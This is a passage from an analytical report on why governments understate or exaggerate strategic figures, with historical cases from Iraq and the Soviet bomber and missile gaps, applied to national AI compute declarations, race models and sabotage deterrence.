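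Kerner and colleagues rely on statistical patterns, which are weaker evidence than a document or a defector, and income estimates for poor countries are so rough that odd patterns can appear by chance. Still, the two studies together are the best support from peacetime statistics for the third view, because they concern the same kind of figure and predict that opposite rewards lead to opposite errors. If a compute treaty exempted countries below, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents, a country with 105,000 would have the same reason to understate its total.

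According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, all governments gain from looking successful, but checks and balances plausibly restrain democracies. Rewards alone therefore don't explain the difference between autocracies and democracies. The paper gives the extreme example of the Soviet census of 1937, after which the state executed the officials in charge because its leaders disliked the results. Later census officials would have known which way to err without being told.

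### Iraq's two audiences

In each case so far, one use of the figure outweighed the others. Before 2003, Iraq had one audience that gave it reason to understate its weapons and another that gave it reason to overstate them. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and economic sanctions were to stay in place until it did. Iraq's first declarations were too low, admitting to chemical weapons but denying that it had made biological ones. It kept up that denial until 1995, when a son-in-law of its leader, Saddam Hussein, defected and talked.

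Iraq had secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, but its officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. In December 2002 Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages saying it had no banned weapons. The United States and its allies didn't believe it and invaded in March 2003. American investigators then found no stockpiles.

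One explanation is that Saddam wanted inspectors to believe he had no weapons but wanted Iran, which Iraq had fought for most of the 1980s, to suspect that he did. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared looking weak to Iran. On this account, Iraq denied in writing that it had weapons and encouraged doubt by obstructing inspectors. Saddam may also have expected little punishment. The political science blog Duck of Minerva notes that Iraq had repeatedly violated the 1991 settlement and that the United States had responded only with occasional air strikes.

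Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, emphasizes instead that further admissions made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, because each one confirmed that Iraq had lied before, while continued denial also prevented it. The leadership also struggled to control the officials who were supposed to carry out its policy. If she is right, some of what foreigners took for a deliberate bluff came from subordinates who kept concealing things out of habit or fear. Saddam's statements to his interrogator are poor evidence against this, since a captured leader would rather claim he had planned a bluff than admit that his officials had disobeyed him.

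The third view doesn't predict whether a government will understate or inflate its figure when two uses favour opposite directions about equally. In the simple model, the gains cancel, *a* is close to zero and the government tells the truth. Iraq's last declaration was true on the main point, but readers had learned from its earlier lies to correct for concealment. Iraq also couldn't prove that the declaration was true, because it had destroyed the weapons without witnesses. A government that hid 50,000 smuggled chips one year and sold them abroad the next would face the same difficulty when it declared a stock without them.

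### Why the known cases mislead

Several of these cases fit the third view only after some adjustment, and Japan's silence about the Yamato hardly fits. The view works best when one use is dominant and known in advance, as with a tonnage limit or an aid threshold. But governments often can't know how a figure will be used, since a chip total they share to build confidence could become the baseline for a limit years later.

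The cases also exaggerate how often governments lie, because people write about disputes and rarely about the thousands of routine declarations that nobody had reason to question. South Africa is a partial exception. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its nuclear material. Inspectors spent a long time investigating apparent gaps in the uranium accounts but found no evidence that the declaration was incomplete. South Africa wanted to end its isolation, which required a declaration that others believed. A list of scandals includes few governments with that motive.

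Counting only exposed lies may also give the wrong balance between understatement and inflation. Suppose governments make 20 declarations that are too low and 20 that are too high, and that outsiders expose three quarters of the inflated figures, because they can ask to see what the government claims to have, but only a quarter of the understated ones. Historians would find 15 inflated declarations and 5 understated ones, and conclude that governments inflate three times as often as they understate.

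The cases in this report lean toward understatement, for reasons that have little to do with how governments usually behave. Most come from arms control, where limits and bans reward low figures. Many of the best-documented lies were also told by governments that were later defeated or collapsed. Allied officers read German and Japanese naval records after 1945, investigators searched Iraq after the invasion, and Bluth could use East German files because East Germany had ceased to exist. Governments that misstated their figures and stayed in power have mostly kept their files closed.

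## Soviet exaggeration in the bomber and missile gaps

In the 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them, first in long-range bombers and then in long-range missiles, when it was behind in both. These "gaps" are the best-known case of a government trying to look stronger than it was. Moscow encouraged both beliefs, but declassified US estimates from those years show that American analysts, generals and politicians supplied much of the exaggeration.

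### Twenty-eight bombers over Moscow

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection Bird and Bird edited for the CIA, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of how Americans tried to count the Bison, a new Soviet jet bomber that might have been able to reach the United States. In April 1954, American air attachés saw at least 12 Bisons, perhaps 20, at a rehearsal for Moscow's May Day air show. On 13 July 1955, Aviation Day, they counted 28, in three successive formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force intelligence officers assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many as it showed, so they doubled the count.

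Some later accounts, including one by Weapons and Warfare, say that ten Soviet bombers were made to look like 28 by circling out of sight and flying past again. According to Kaplan, intelligence analysts suggested this years afterwards, but nobody has confirmed it. Even if it happened, it would explain little of the American forecasts, which were far higher. The official forecast in 1956 was that the Soviet Union would have 500 bombers able to reach the United States within four or five years, and at one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 of the Bison type alone.

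These forecasts came mostly from assumptions about a factory. The Fili plant, which made all the Bisons, stood in Moscow, where Americans could watch aircraft take off and new buildings go up. They knew its floor space from German aerial photographs taken during the war. Air Force analysts worked out how many bombers it could make if it ran two shifts, built in batches of ten and became more efficient at the usual rate, and they assumed that a second plant would follow. A forecast of 500 long-range bombers also looked right because American studies suggested that the Soviet Union would need about that many to hit its presumed targets.

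The CIA had no authority to analyse foreign forces, but its economists could estimate Soviet military spending, which gave them grounds to study bomber production. Edward Proctor's team studied the attachés' photographs and found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, and that its output was about half the Air Force's estimate.

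More evidence came from the U-2, the CIA's high-altitude spy plane. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons. According to The Cold War Museum, the CIA sent the first U-2 flight over Soviet territory, on 4 July 1956, to count Bisons at the main military airfields. U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, and by the end of August the CIA's photo interpreters had shown that the Air Force was wrong. C&E Museum's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, which reprints the CIA's account, attributes this finding to all eight flights between 20 June and 10 July, five of them over the Soviet Union. A popular version of the story is nearly the reverse. In it, a U-2 photographed about 30 Bisons at one airfield, and analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bomber bases without realising that they were looking at almost the whole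 fleet.

The argument went on for another year, perhaps because so few people knew that the U-2 existed. Soviet factories built between 90 and 125 Bisons in total, and the whole Soviet heavy-bomber force never reached half of the predicted 500 in the years the forecasts covered.

By then the alarm had already led the government to speed up production of the B-52. Early in 1956 the Air Force's chief of staff had told senators that the Soviet Union had more Bisons than the United States had bombers, according to Weapons and Warfare. He must have meant the new B-52s, since the Air Force had more than a thousand older jet bombers. According to a speech that Time excerpted, the United States had 600 heavy bombers by October 1961, several times the Soviet number.

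Moscow had published no total for its bombers but had put on an air show. If the planes flew past only once, the 28 bombers counted there were real. The display was effective because Americans could see so little else of the Soviet bomber force. Eight days later, President Eisenhower proposed that each country let the other's reconnaissance aircraft fly over its territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, dismissed the idea as spying.

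### What Khrushchev claimed about missiles

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to another continent in about half an hour. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Both achievements were real, but Khrushchev went on to exaggerate Soviet missile production. On 5 February 1959 he said the country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also boasted that its factories "were turning out missiles like sausages", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The first Soviet ICBM did not go on combat duty until January 1960.

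Khrushchev came closest to giving a number in November 1959, when he told journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. He did not give their range, and the Soviet Union was making shorter-range missiles in large numbers.

Khrushchev's other statements were more modest than his reputation suggests. In *Khrushchev on Nuclear Strategy*, a CIA staff study, Gallagher and Southard (1960) reviewed his statements since the spring of 1957 and found that he had never claimed a decisive advantage. In 1958 he told an American visitor that his country had kept up in the arms race and was ahead "in some ways". In June 1959 he told another visitor that if the Soviet Union spent 30 billion roubles on missiles over five or six years, it could destroy every industrial centre in the United States and Europe. This was a threat, but it implied that the Soviet Union couldn't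 yet do so. In January 1960 he claimed a lead in missiles but conceded that the West might draw level and that a war would bring "great calamities" on his own people.

### Where the 500 missiles came from

American intelligence agencies estimated on 12 November 1957 that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if it rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan argues that after the forecast of 500 Soviet bombers collapsed, the Air Force kept the number and applied it to missiles. The CIA's analysts went along because most of them also believed that the Soviet Union wanted a large force aimed at America, and missiles now seemed the obvious way to get one.

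The same month, a panel Eisenhower had appointed, known as the Gaither committee after its first chairman, gave him a secret report on how the country could survive a nuclear attack. The panel warned that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959, and proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on shelters. The Washington Post described the report in December, but most of its readers couldn't know that the missile forecasts behind such warnings were based on almost no evidence.

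American estimates were highest in late 1957 and 1958, and the CIA lowered its own in 1959 and 1960, as Khrushchev's boasts were becoming more specific. This suggests that his words contributed less to the missile gap than American assumptions did. But they had some effect. After his speech of February 1959, the CIA asked specialists in Soviet propaganda to analyse his claims, and a CIA paper that June accepted as fact that mass production of ICBMs had begun.

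US intelligence did not find the evidence that a rapid Soviet missile build-up should have produced. By August 1958 the Soviet Union had test-fired only six ICBMs. A panel of outside experts expected the total to reach 30 to 40 by July 1959. When they met in August 1959 it was 25, and they concluded that the programme was "deliberate". CIA analysts consulted American contractors and estimated that deploying 500 missiles might take up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen such a workforce. By April 1960 an interagency group had reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range.

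The Air Force replied that the United States was looking in the wrong places. This was a reasonable objection, since U-2s had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, told officials that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. People who believe a rival is hiding its weapons will not accept photographs without weapons as evidence that they are wrong.

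The agencies' estimates converged only as the evidence improved. CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) lists each agency's 1960 forecasts for mid-1961. The later figures below come from the June 1961 estimate, which Bird and Bird reproduce, and the September 1961 estimate, which is in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

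| When they made the estimate | CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 | 10 to 25 |

CIA analysts later concluded that the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers in mid-1961 or just after. The Air Force's 1960 forecast for that period was about 50 times that number, and even the estimate that ended the controversy was at least double. The Arms Control Association counts only two launchers by the end of 1960, perhaps because it leaves out those at the test range.

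### Who had reason to believe in a gap

A large Soviet missile force would have justified a large American one, run mostly by the Air Force. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for funding, so they gained from low estimates of Soviet missiles. Their estimates turned out to be the most accurate, but officials in Washington discounted them because the motive was so plain. The Navy also had a poor record. For years after the first Soviet atomic test, the head of naval intelligence didn't believe the Soviet Union had a bomb.

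The dispute reached Congress through Thomas Lanphier, a former Air Force officer who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile. In 1958 he told Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator with presidential ambitions, that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had the claim investigated, and the most likely explanation was that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles. Lanphier also argued that a country that had fired only six test missiles could not have 100 ICBMs ready by 1959 or 1960. He was right, and over the next few months Dulles and his staff also concluded that the official forecast was too high.

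In an August 1958 speech, *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, another Democratic senator, John F. Kennedy, put the most dangerous years at 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union, but doubted that it could do so after a Soviet first strike. Licklider (1970), in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, calls this fear the "deterrence gap". Eisenhower's spokesmen generally conceded that the Soviet Union might have more missiles for a while but denied that it could destroy America's ability to strike back.

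Kennedy used the issue for his own ends, but he probably wasn't lying about the missiles. The Arms Control Association notes that the intelligence agencies had given him estimates that they later lowered, although he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what officials told him. Analysts at RAND, a research institute that the Air Force funded, had less information because the CIA stopped sending its yearly estimates to contractors after 1958. The last one they received came from the year the estimates peaked. They tested their conclusions against a cautious assumption of 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, without knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

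Eisenhower was calmer about the missile gap because he had already seen the bomber gap disappear. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary why the predicted bombers had never appeared, and learned that the estimates had assumed a second factory that the Soviets never built. But he couldn't explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2.

In January 1960 Eisenhower's defence secretary said the estimates now covered what the Soviet Union would probably do instead of what it could do. The earlier method compared the largest force the Soviet Union might build with the force the United States planned to build, which would have shown a gap in almost any year. Critics saw the change as a trick to make the gap disappear.

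### Satellites, a spy and a speech

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph Plesetsk, a suspected missile base, and the flights over its territory ended. That August the CIA recovered film from its first successful spy satellite, which had photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. In December another satellite photographed an ICBM site. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the West, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed.

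By then analysts understood why the Soviet ICBM force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but enormous. Its fuel couldn't stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed a lot of equipment. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. One of the new missiles exploded on the launch pad in October 1960 and killed the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Khrushchev was therefore boasting about a missile his government had largely given up on, while its replacement still had problems.

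In September 1961 US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, although they had good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where bases were most likely. The Air Force disagreed and said about 50 launchers were already operational. The agencies noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength".

Kennedy, now president, had to decide whether to tell Moscow that the United States knew there was no missile gap. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in early 1961 that there was none. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, later recalled in an interview with WGBH that this embarrassed the White House. By the autumn Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin, and the embarrassment mattered less. On 21 October Gilpatric told an audience of businessmen that the United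 States could do at least as much damage after a surprise attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. He cited the "hard facts of United States nuclear superiority" but gave no number for Soviet missiles.

Gilpatric later said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the speech was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was ready for any threat to Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to strengthen their conventional forces. Washington also briefed the allies in detail, knowing that Soviet agents had penetrated some of their governments, according to a letter held by the National Library of Medicine and apparently written by someone involved. Moscow would therefore learn from a source it trusted how much the Americans knew.

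### What the bluff gained and what it cost

When Khrushchev's son asked him at the time why he exaggerated, he said that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans "believed in our power", according to the Arms Control Association. This is the clearest statement of his motive, but it comes from his son's memoir, published long afterwards. Mihalka notes in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* that there is little direct evidence of Soviet leaders' aims, so historians have had to infer them from what the leaders said and built.

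In a 1966 book, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush argued that Khrushchev wanted to extract concessions, above all over Berlin. If so, he gained little. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept his terms for the city, but NATO held together and he let the deadline pass.

Khrushchev's missile bluff may have been more useful at home than abroad. In January 1960 he proposed cutting the armed forces by 1.2 million men, about a third, and argued that the new missiles made this safe. A leader who wants to spend less on soldiers has a reason to exaggerate his missiles to his own generals and citizens, whatever foreigners believe. Horelick and Rush paid less attention to this domestic motive, which would explain why Khrushchev kept boasting after the pressure on Berlin had failed.

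The exaggeration may also have deterred an American attack when the Soviet Union was weak. Khrushchev had some reason to fear one. In July 1961, military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for a nuclear first strike, and some officials believed that American missile superiority would be great enough for one in late 1963, according to The American Prospect (1994). But the United States had not attacked in the early 1950s either, when the Soviet Union was even weaker and boasted less.

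The drawbacks of Soviet exaggeration are easier to see than the benefits. After Sputnik, the American government started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and it eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The first-strike plans that worried Moscow depended on this growing American lead. On this reading, the Soviet Union provoked a build-up that it couldn't match for years.

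Historians disagree about how much of the build-up the bluff caused. Kennedy's government settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that the missile gap did not exist. Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force had first asked for several thousand, partly because it feared falling behind the Navy, and the strategist Desmond Ball concluded that the final number was a political compromise. In 1967 McNamara explained the build-up differently, saying that the Soviet Union had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many, and that the United States had to insure against that. If he was right, uncertainty about Soviet plans drove the build-up more than Soviet boasts did, and much of it might have happened even if Soviet leaders had not boasted.

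After Gilpatric's speech exposed the bluff, the Soviet defence minister accused the United States of preparing a surprise attack, and the following year Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for such missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet territory but not America. Missiles based in Cuba could reach the United States and help make up for his shortage of ICBMs. Some historians therefore regard the Cuban missile crisis as a consequence of the failed bluff, while others think he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

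American analysts then began to make the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, their forecasts in the 1960s tended to be too low because they didn't realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match American missiles. They may also have been wary of raising another false alarm, but that is harder to show.

### What carries over to compute

American analysts could misjudge China's chip output the way they misjudged the Fili factory. Suppose a Chinese plant starts 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 AI chips. If 30% of the chips work, the plant makes 180,000 working chips a month. If analysts assume that 60% work, they will estimate 360,000, and if they also expect an identical plant to open next year, they will forecast 720,000. That forecast would be four times the real output even though nobody had lied to them, and a false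 Chinese declaration of 500,000 would look low beside it.

The evidence is also better for some parts of a country's chip stock than for others, as it was for Soviet weapons. In June 1961, the CIA said that its bomber counts rested on good production information, while its missile counts depended much more on indirect evidence and insight into Soviet military thinking (CIA 1961). Legally exported Nvidia chips are like the bombers because the seller has records of them. For smuggled chips and those made by Huawei's suppliers, the evidence is more indirect, as it was for missiles, so a government that wanted to exaggerate its compute would do best to exaggerate those.

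Real achievements make exaggeration easier to believe. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, and people concluded that it must have many. An impressive Chinese AI model might similarly persuade people that its developer has a huge stock of chips, although DeepSeek claimed to have trained V3 on about 2,000. Confusing categories could also inflate estimates. Lanphier's sources apparently mixed up missiles of different ranges, much as readers can mix up supercomputer speeds for high-precision arithmetic with AI speeds for low-precision arithmetic.

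Many people also compare a rival's plans with their own country's present stock. A minister who wants a larger budget could compare the 9,800 exaflops that China aims to have by 2030 with today's American total and announce a compute gap. American AI companies that want permits for data centres would have a reason to repeat the claim. Unlike the Air Force, though, chip companies do not all benefit when a rival looks strong. Nvidia gains if Washington believes that export controls have failed, while a company that wants protection from Chinese competitors gains if Washington believes that the controls are working.

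### Where the comparison fails

Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet strength in speeches and displays, but he never had to write a number on an agreed form. His boast that the Soviet Union was producing missiles "like sausages" gave no figure that anyone could disprove. When the SALT talks on limiting strategic weapons began in 1969, Soviet negotiators worked at first from American figures for Soviet forces. They supplied an official count only for the second treaty, in 1979, when the Soviet Union had caught up and had little reason to exaggerate. A government that boasts in public may therefore refuse to give another government a figure, and we can't tell from the Soviet case whether it would have put the boast in writing.

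The Soviet case casts doubt on one assumption of the simple model. The model assumes that declaring chips that don't exist is riskier than hiding real ones, because rivals can ask to see what a government declares. Americans could ask to see Soviet missiles, but Khrushchev could refuse, and he lost little by doing so for four years. The assumption holds only if rivals have a right to inspect or some other way to find out. Satellites now monitor data centres much more closely than U-2s monitored Soviet bases.

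Trade also makes it harder to exaggerate AI compute by a large amount. The Soviet state designed, made and owned its bombers, so no foreign supplier had sales figures to check against its claims. Most advanced AI chips come from a few firms, and companies buy them, often from abroad. If a country without chip factories declared a million H100-equivalents after buying 200,000, the seller's accounts would not match the claim, and few governments would want to say they had smuggled the rest. China could exaggerate more because it has its own factories, but it would have to persuade the companies that use the chips not to give their investors different figures.

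Chips also have no known threshold like the one that made missiles frightening. American planners thought that about 100 ICBMs could destroy nearly all the bomber bases in the United States, so the difference between four missiles and 100 might have decided a war. A government that doubled its declared compute might worry its rivals, but it could hardly convince them that they were about to lose the ability to strike back.

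Khrushchev knew roughly how many ICBMs he had, and American analysts spent years trying to work out what he knew. A minister who declares a country's AI compute may not know whether companies and provinces have padded the total, so even a spy in the minister's office might get the wrong number.

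## How rivals respond to a larger or smaller figure

After Khrushchev boasted about his missiles, the United States built far more than the Soviet Union had, though it might have done so anyway. A government deciding how much compute to declare can't be sure how its rivals will react. A large total could convince them that they will never catch up or push them to build faster, while a small one could let them relax or make them think they can win. Much depends on how close the race already seems.

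### A race between two states

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. Each state has a fixed capability and decides how much to invest in safety, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety. The winner then uses the technology. The chance that it works equals the winner's safety level, and if it fails, it causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 point for its own safe victory, 1 − η for its rival's, and 0 for a disaster, where η measures the enmity between the two.

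The state that performs better doesn't always win, because research involves luck. If the two performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂,

chance that state 1 wins = e^(*m* · *k*₁) ÷ [e^(*m* · *k*₁) + e^(*m* · *k*₂)]

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 95% of the time if *m* is 6.

The paper compares three situations. If capabilities are unknown, neither state knows even its own, and both choose the same level of safety. If capabilities are private, each state knows only its own. Strong states then invest more in safety, while weak ones cut corners because they are probably behind. If capabilities are public, the gap between them matters most. States that are far apart compete less, because the follower has little hope of winning. States that are close cut corners on safety, because a little extra speed could decide the race.

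Openness therefore makes the race safer than secrecy does, unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's simulated example, secrecy becomes safer when *m* reaches 6. The paper predicts that decisiveness will rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast its remaining work accurately, and it pressed on despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

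### A leader and a follower who lie

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat what states know as fixed, so no state in their model can lie. They also model capability as a result of national income and military spending, not chips. Applying the model to false compute declarations therefore goes beyond the paper, and the numbers below are invented.

Suppose the leader has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, the follower has 750,000, and a million chips are worth one point of capability, so the gap is 0.25. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the paper's formulas give the leader a safety level equal to the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, and the follower (1 − η) times the leader's level. If η is 0.5, the leader chooses 50% safety and the follower 25%. The leader wins narrowly, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

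Now let one country lie while the other believes the figure and acts on it.

| Declaration | Winner | Chance of disaster | Liar's points (if honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | Leader | 50% | |
| Leader declares 1,250,000 | Leader | 25% | 0.75 (0.50) |
| Leader declares 800,000 | Leader | 70% | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Follower declares 500,000 | Follower | 25% | 0.75 (0.25) |
| Follower declares 950,000 | Leader | 90% | 0.05 (0.25) |

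Each country gains by making the gap look wider. If the leader inflates its total, the follower thinks it has lost and takes fewer safety risks, so the leader can win more safely. If the follower understates its total, the leader thinks it can take full safety precautions and still win, and the follower overtakes it. A follower that exaggerates its total does worst, because the frightened leader races recklessly to stay ahead and the follower still loses.

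This result does not support a general tendency to under-declare or over-declare. It also depends on effort having enough influence on who wins the race. If luck mattered much more than effort, both countries would choose full safety whatever the other declared, and neither would gain from lying.

The bigger assumption is that the rival believes the figure. If it ignores an unchecked declaration, as Fearon's argument suggests it should, the countries are back in the private case, where each acts on its own capability and its general idea of the other's. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the missile gap in this category. In their account, the Soviet Union hoped the United States would give up the race, but the Americans believed they were behind and took risks to catch up. The example is weaker than it looks, because American estimates of Soviet missiles peaked before Khrushchev's most specific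 boasts. Sputnik, a public demonstration by a close competitor, is a better example. The United States launched its own satellite within four months.

High enmity could also reverse the leader's incentive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager mention an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes a race riskier when enmity is high. A leader that exaggerated its lead over a bitter enemy might provoke that rival into taking desperate risks. In a summary of their paper, the three researchers warn against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

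### When rivals can respond

The race in that model happens only once, so neither state can react to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competing firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. If the danger is great enough, the firms slow down out of self-interest. If it is small, they race, and in between they may do either.

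A slowdown is harder to sustain if each firm can hide its latest capabilities for a while. If the safe pace is half the maximum and progress stays hidden for six months, a firm that secretly works at full speed gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Cheating becomes more tempting the longer progress can stay hidden.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If the two governments had agreed to slow down, undeclared chips could help one of them build a hidden lead, and even suspecting that chips were undeclared could lead the other to resume racing. Openness is more valuable under such an agreement than in a one-off race because a rival that sees a breach can respond. However, the model includes AI capabilities but not chips, so a false compute total matters in it only if the undeclared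 chips produce capabilities that rivals can't see.

Neither model covers lying. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest voluntary disclosure and spying as extensions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which models two countries considering a moratorium, leaves each country's uncertainty about who is ahead to future work.

### The threat of sabotage

A follower that thinks it has lost could also attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would disable a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain lasting dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. It would use covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and missiles if necessary. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, although it relies on attacking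 before the rival succeeds rather than on retaliation.

If rivals would sabotage a state close to the lead in AI, that state has a strong reason to understate its compute. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, and calls this rational because it helps them avoid sabotage. A state further behind has less to fear, so it could still exaggerate.

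A low figure protects a government only while rivals believe it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state that protects its projects against attack and refuses transparency gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. Rivals would see a secret data centre in much the same way. A government that accurately declared 2 million chips might worry its rivals, but one that declared 1.5 million and was caught with 2 million would look as if it were preparing to dominate them.

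Some critics doubt that the attacks would happen. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI able to improve itself without human help could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If the critics are right, governments have little reason to under-declare out of fear of sabotage, though they could still do so out of fear of losing their chip supply.

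Other objections to deterrence leave the motive for hiding intact or strengthen it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research institute RAND argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat of attack might not stop anyone. A government that reasoned this way would continue its programme and have strong reason to conceal it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft treaty on superintelligence, says in *Refining MAIM* that the thresholds for an attack are unclear and impossible to monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals, for example, have never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response. But a government that doesn't know what compute total would provoke an attack may declare a figure well below its best guess of that total.

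Better defences against sabotage could make a large declaration more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become hard to sabotage covertly, rivals could deter them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be very unstable. A government that seemed close to dominance would then risk open war.

All of this assumes that rivals would treat a chip total as a sign of imminent superintelligence. The activity that Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter is fully automated AI research. A country with 500,000 chips might be doing this while one with 2 million uses them to run chatbots. Arnold gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. If officials make such mistakes, governments have a reason to under-declare even when they use their chips for harmless purposes.

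### Can a leader show that it is harmless?

A leading state could declare its full compute without provoking an attack if rivals trusted it not to abuse its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could persuade other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A country's current good behaviour is weak evidence of future restraint, because AI could free it from the constraints it faces now, and because leaders and their aims change.

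Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help much. Suppose a peaceful government values avoiding a preventive attack at 10 points, while an aggressive one values it at 60 because it also expects to dominate everyone afterwards. The aggressive government would then be willing to match whatever the peaceful one would pay to look peaceful.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that a government loses if it breaks its word. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The deposit would have to be very large, since dominance might be worth more to the United States than the chips.

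A false declaration could make a deposit of chips abroad look more generous. If the United States had 4 million chips and kept 1 million abroad, it would risk a quarter of its stock. If it declared only 2 million, including those abroad, it would seem to risk half. Patell and Guest don't discuss this trick, but it gives a government a reason to under-declare even while it tries to win trust.

In the most reliable form of reassurance that Patell and Guest describe, a state would make abuse impossible, for example by building only AI systems that can't help with an attack. Rivals would also have to know that the state had no other systems, and Patell and Guest say that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of compute. A government that relied on this method would need to declare its compute accurately.

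The United States can demonstrate restraint more easily when rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible, whether the United States is close to it, or whether it would abuse it. This gives the United States a reason to declare less compute, because rivals that think it is further from dominance need less reassurance. But if rivals discovered the lie, they would lose the trust that the United States was trying to build. Patell and Guest also note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, so a leader may not need to offer much reassurance to prevent one.

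### How well compute tracks capability

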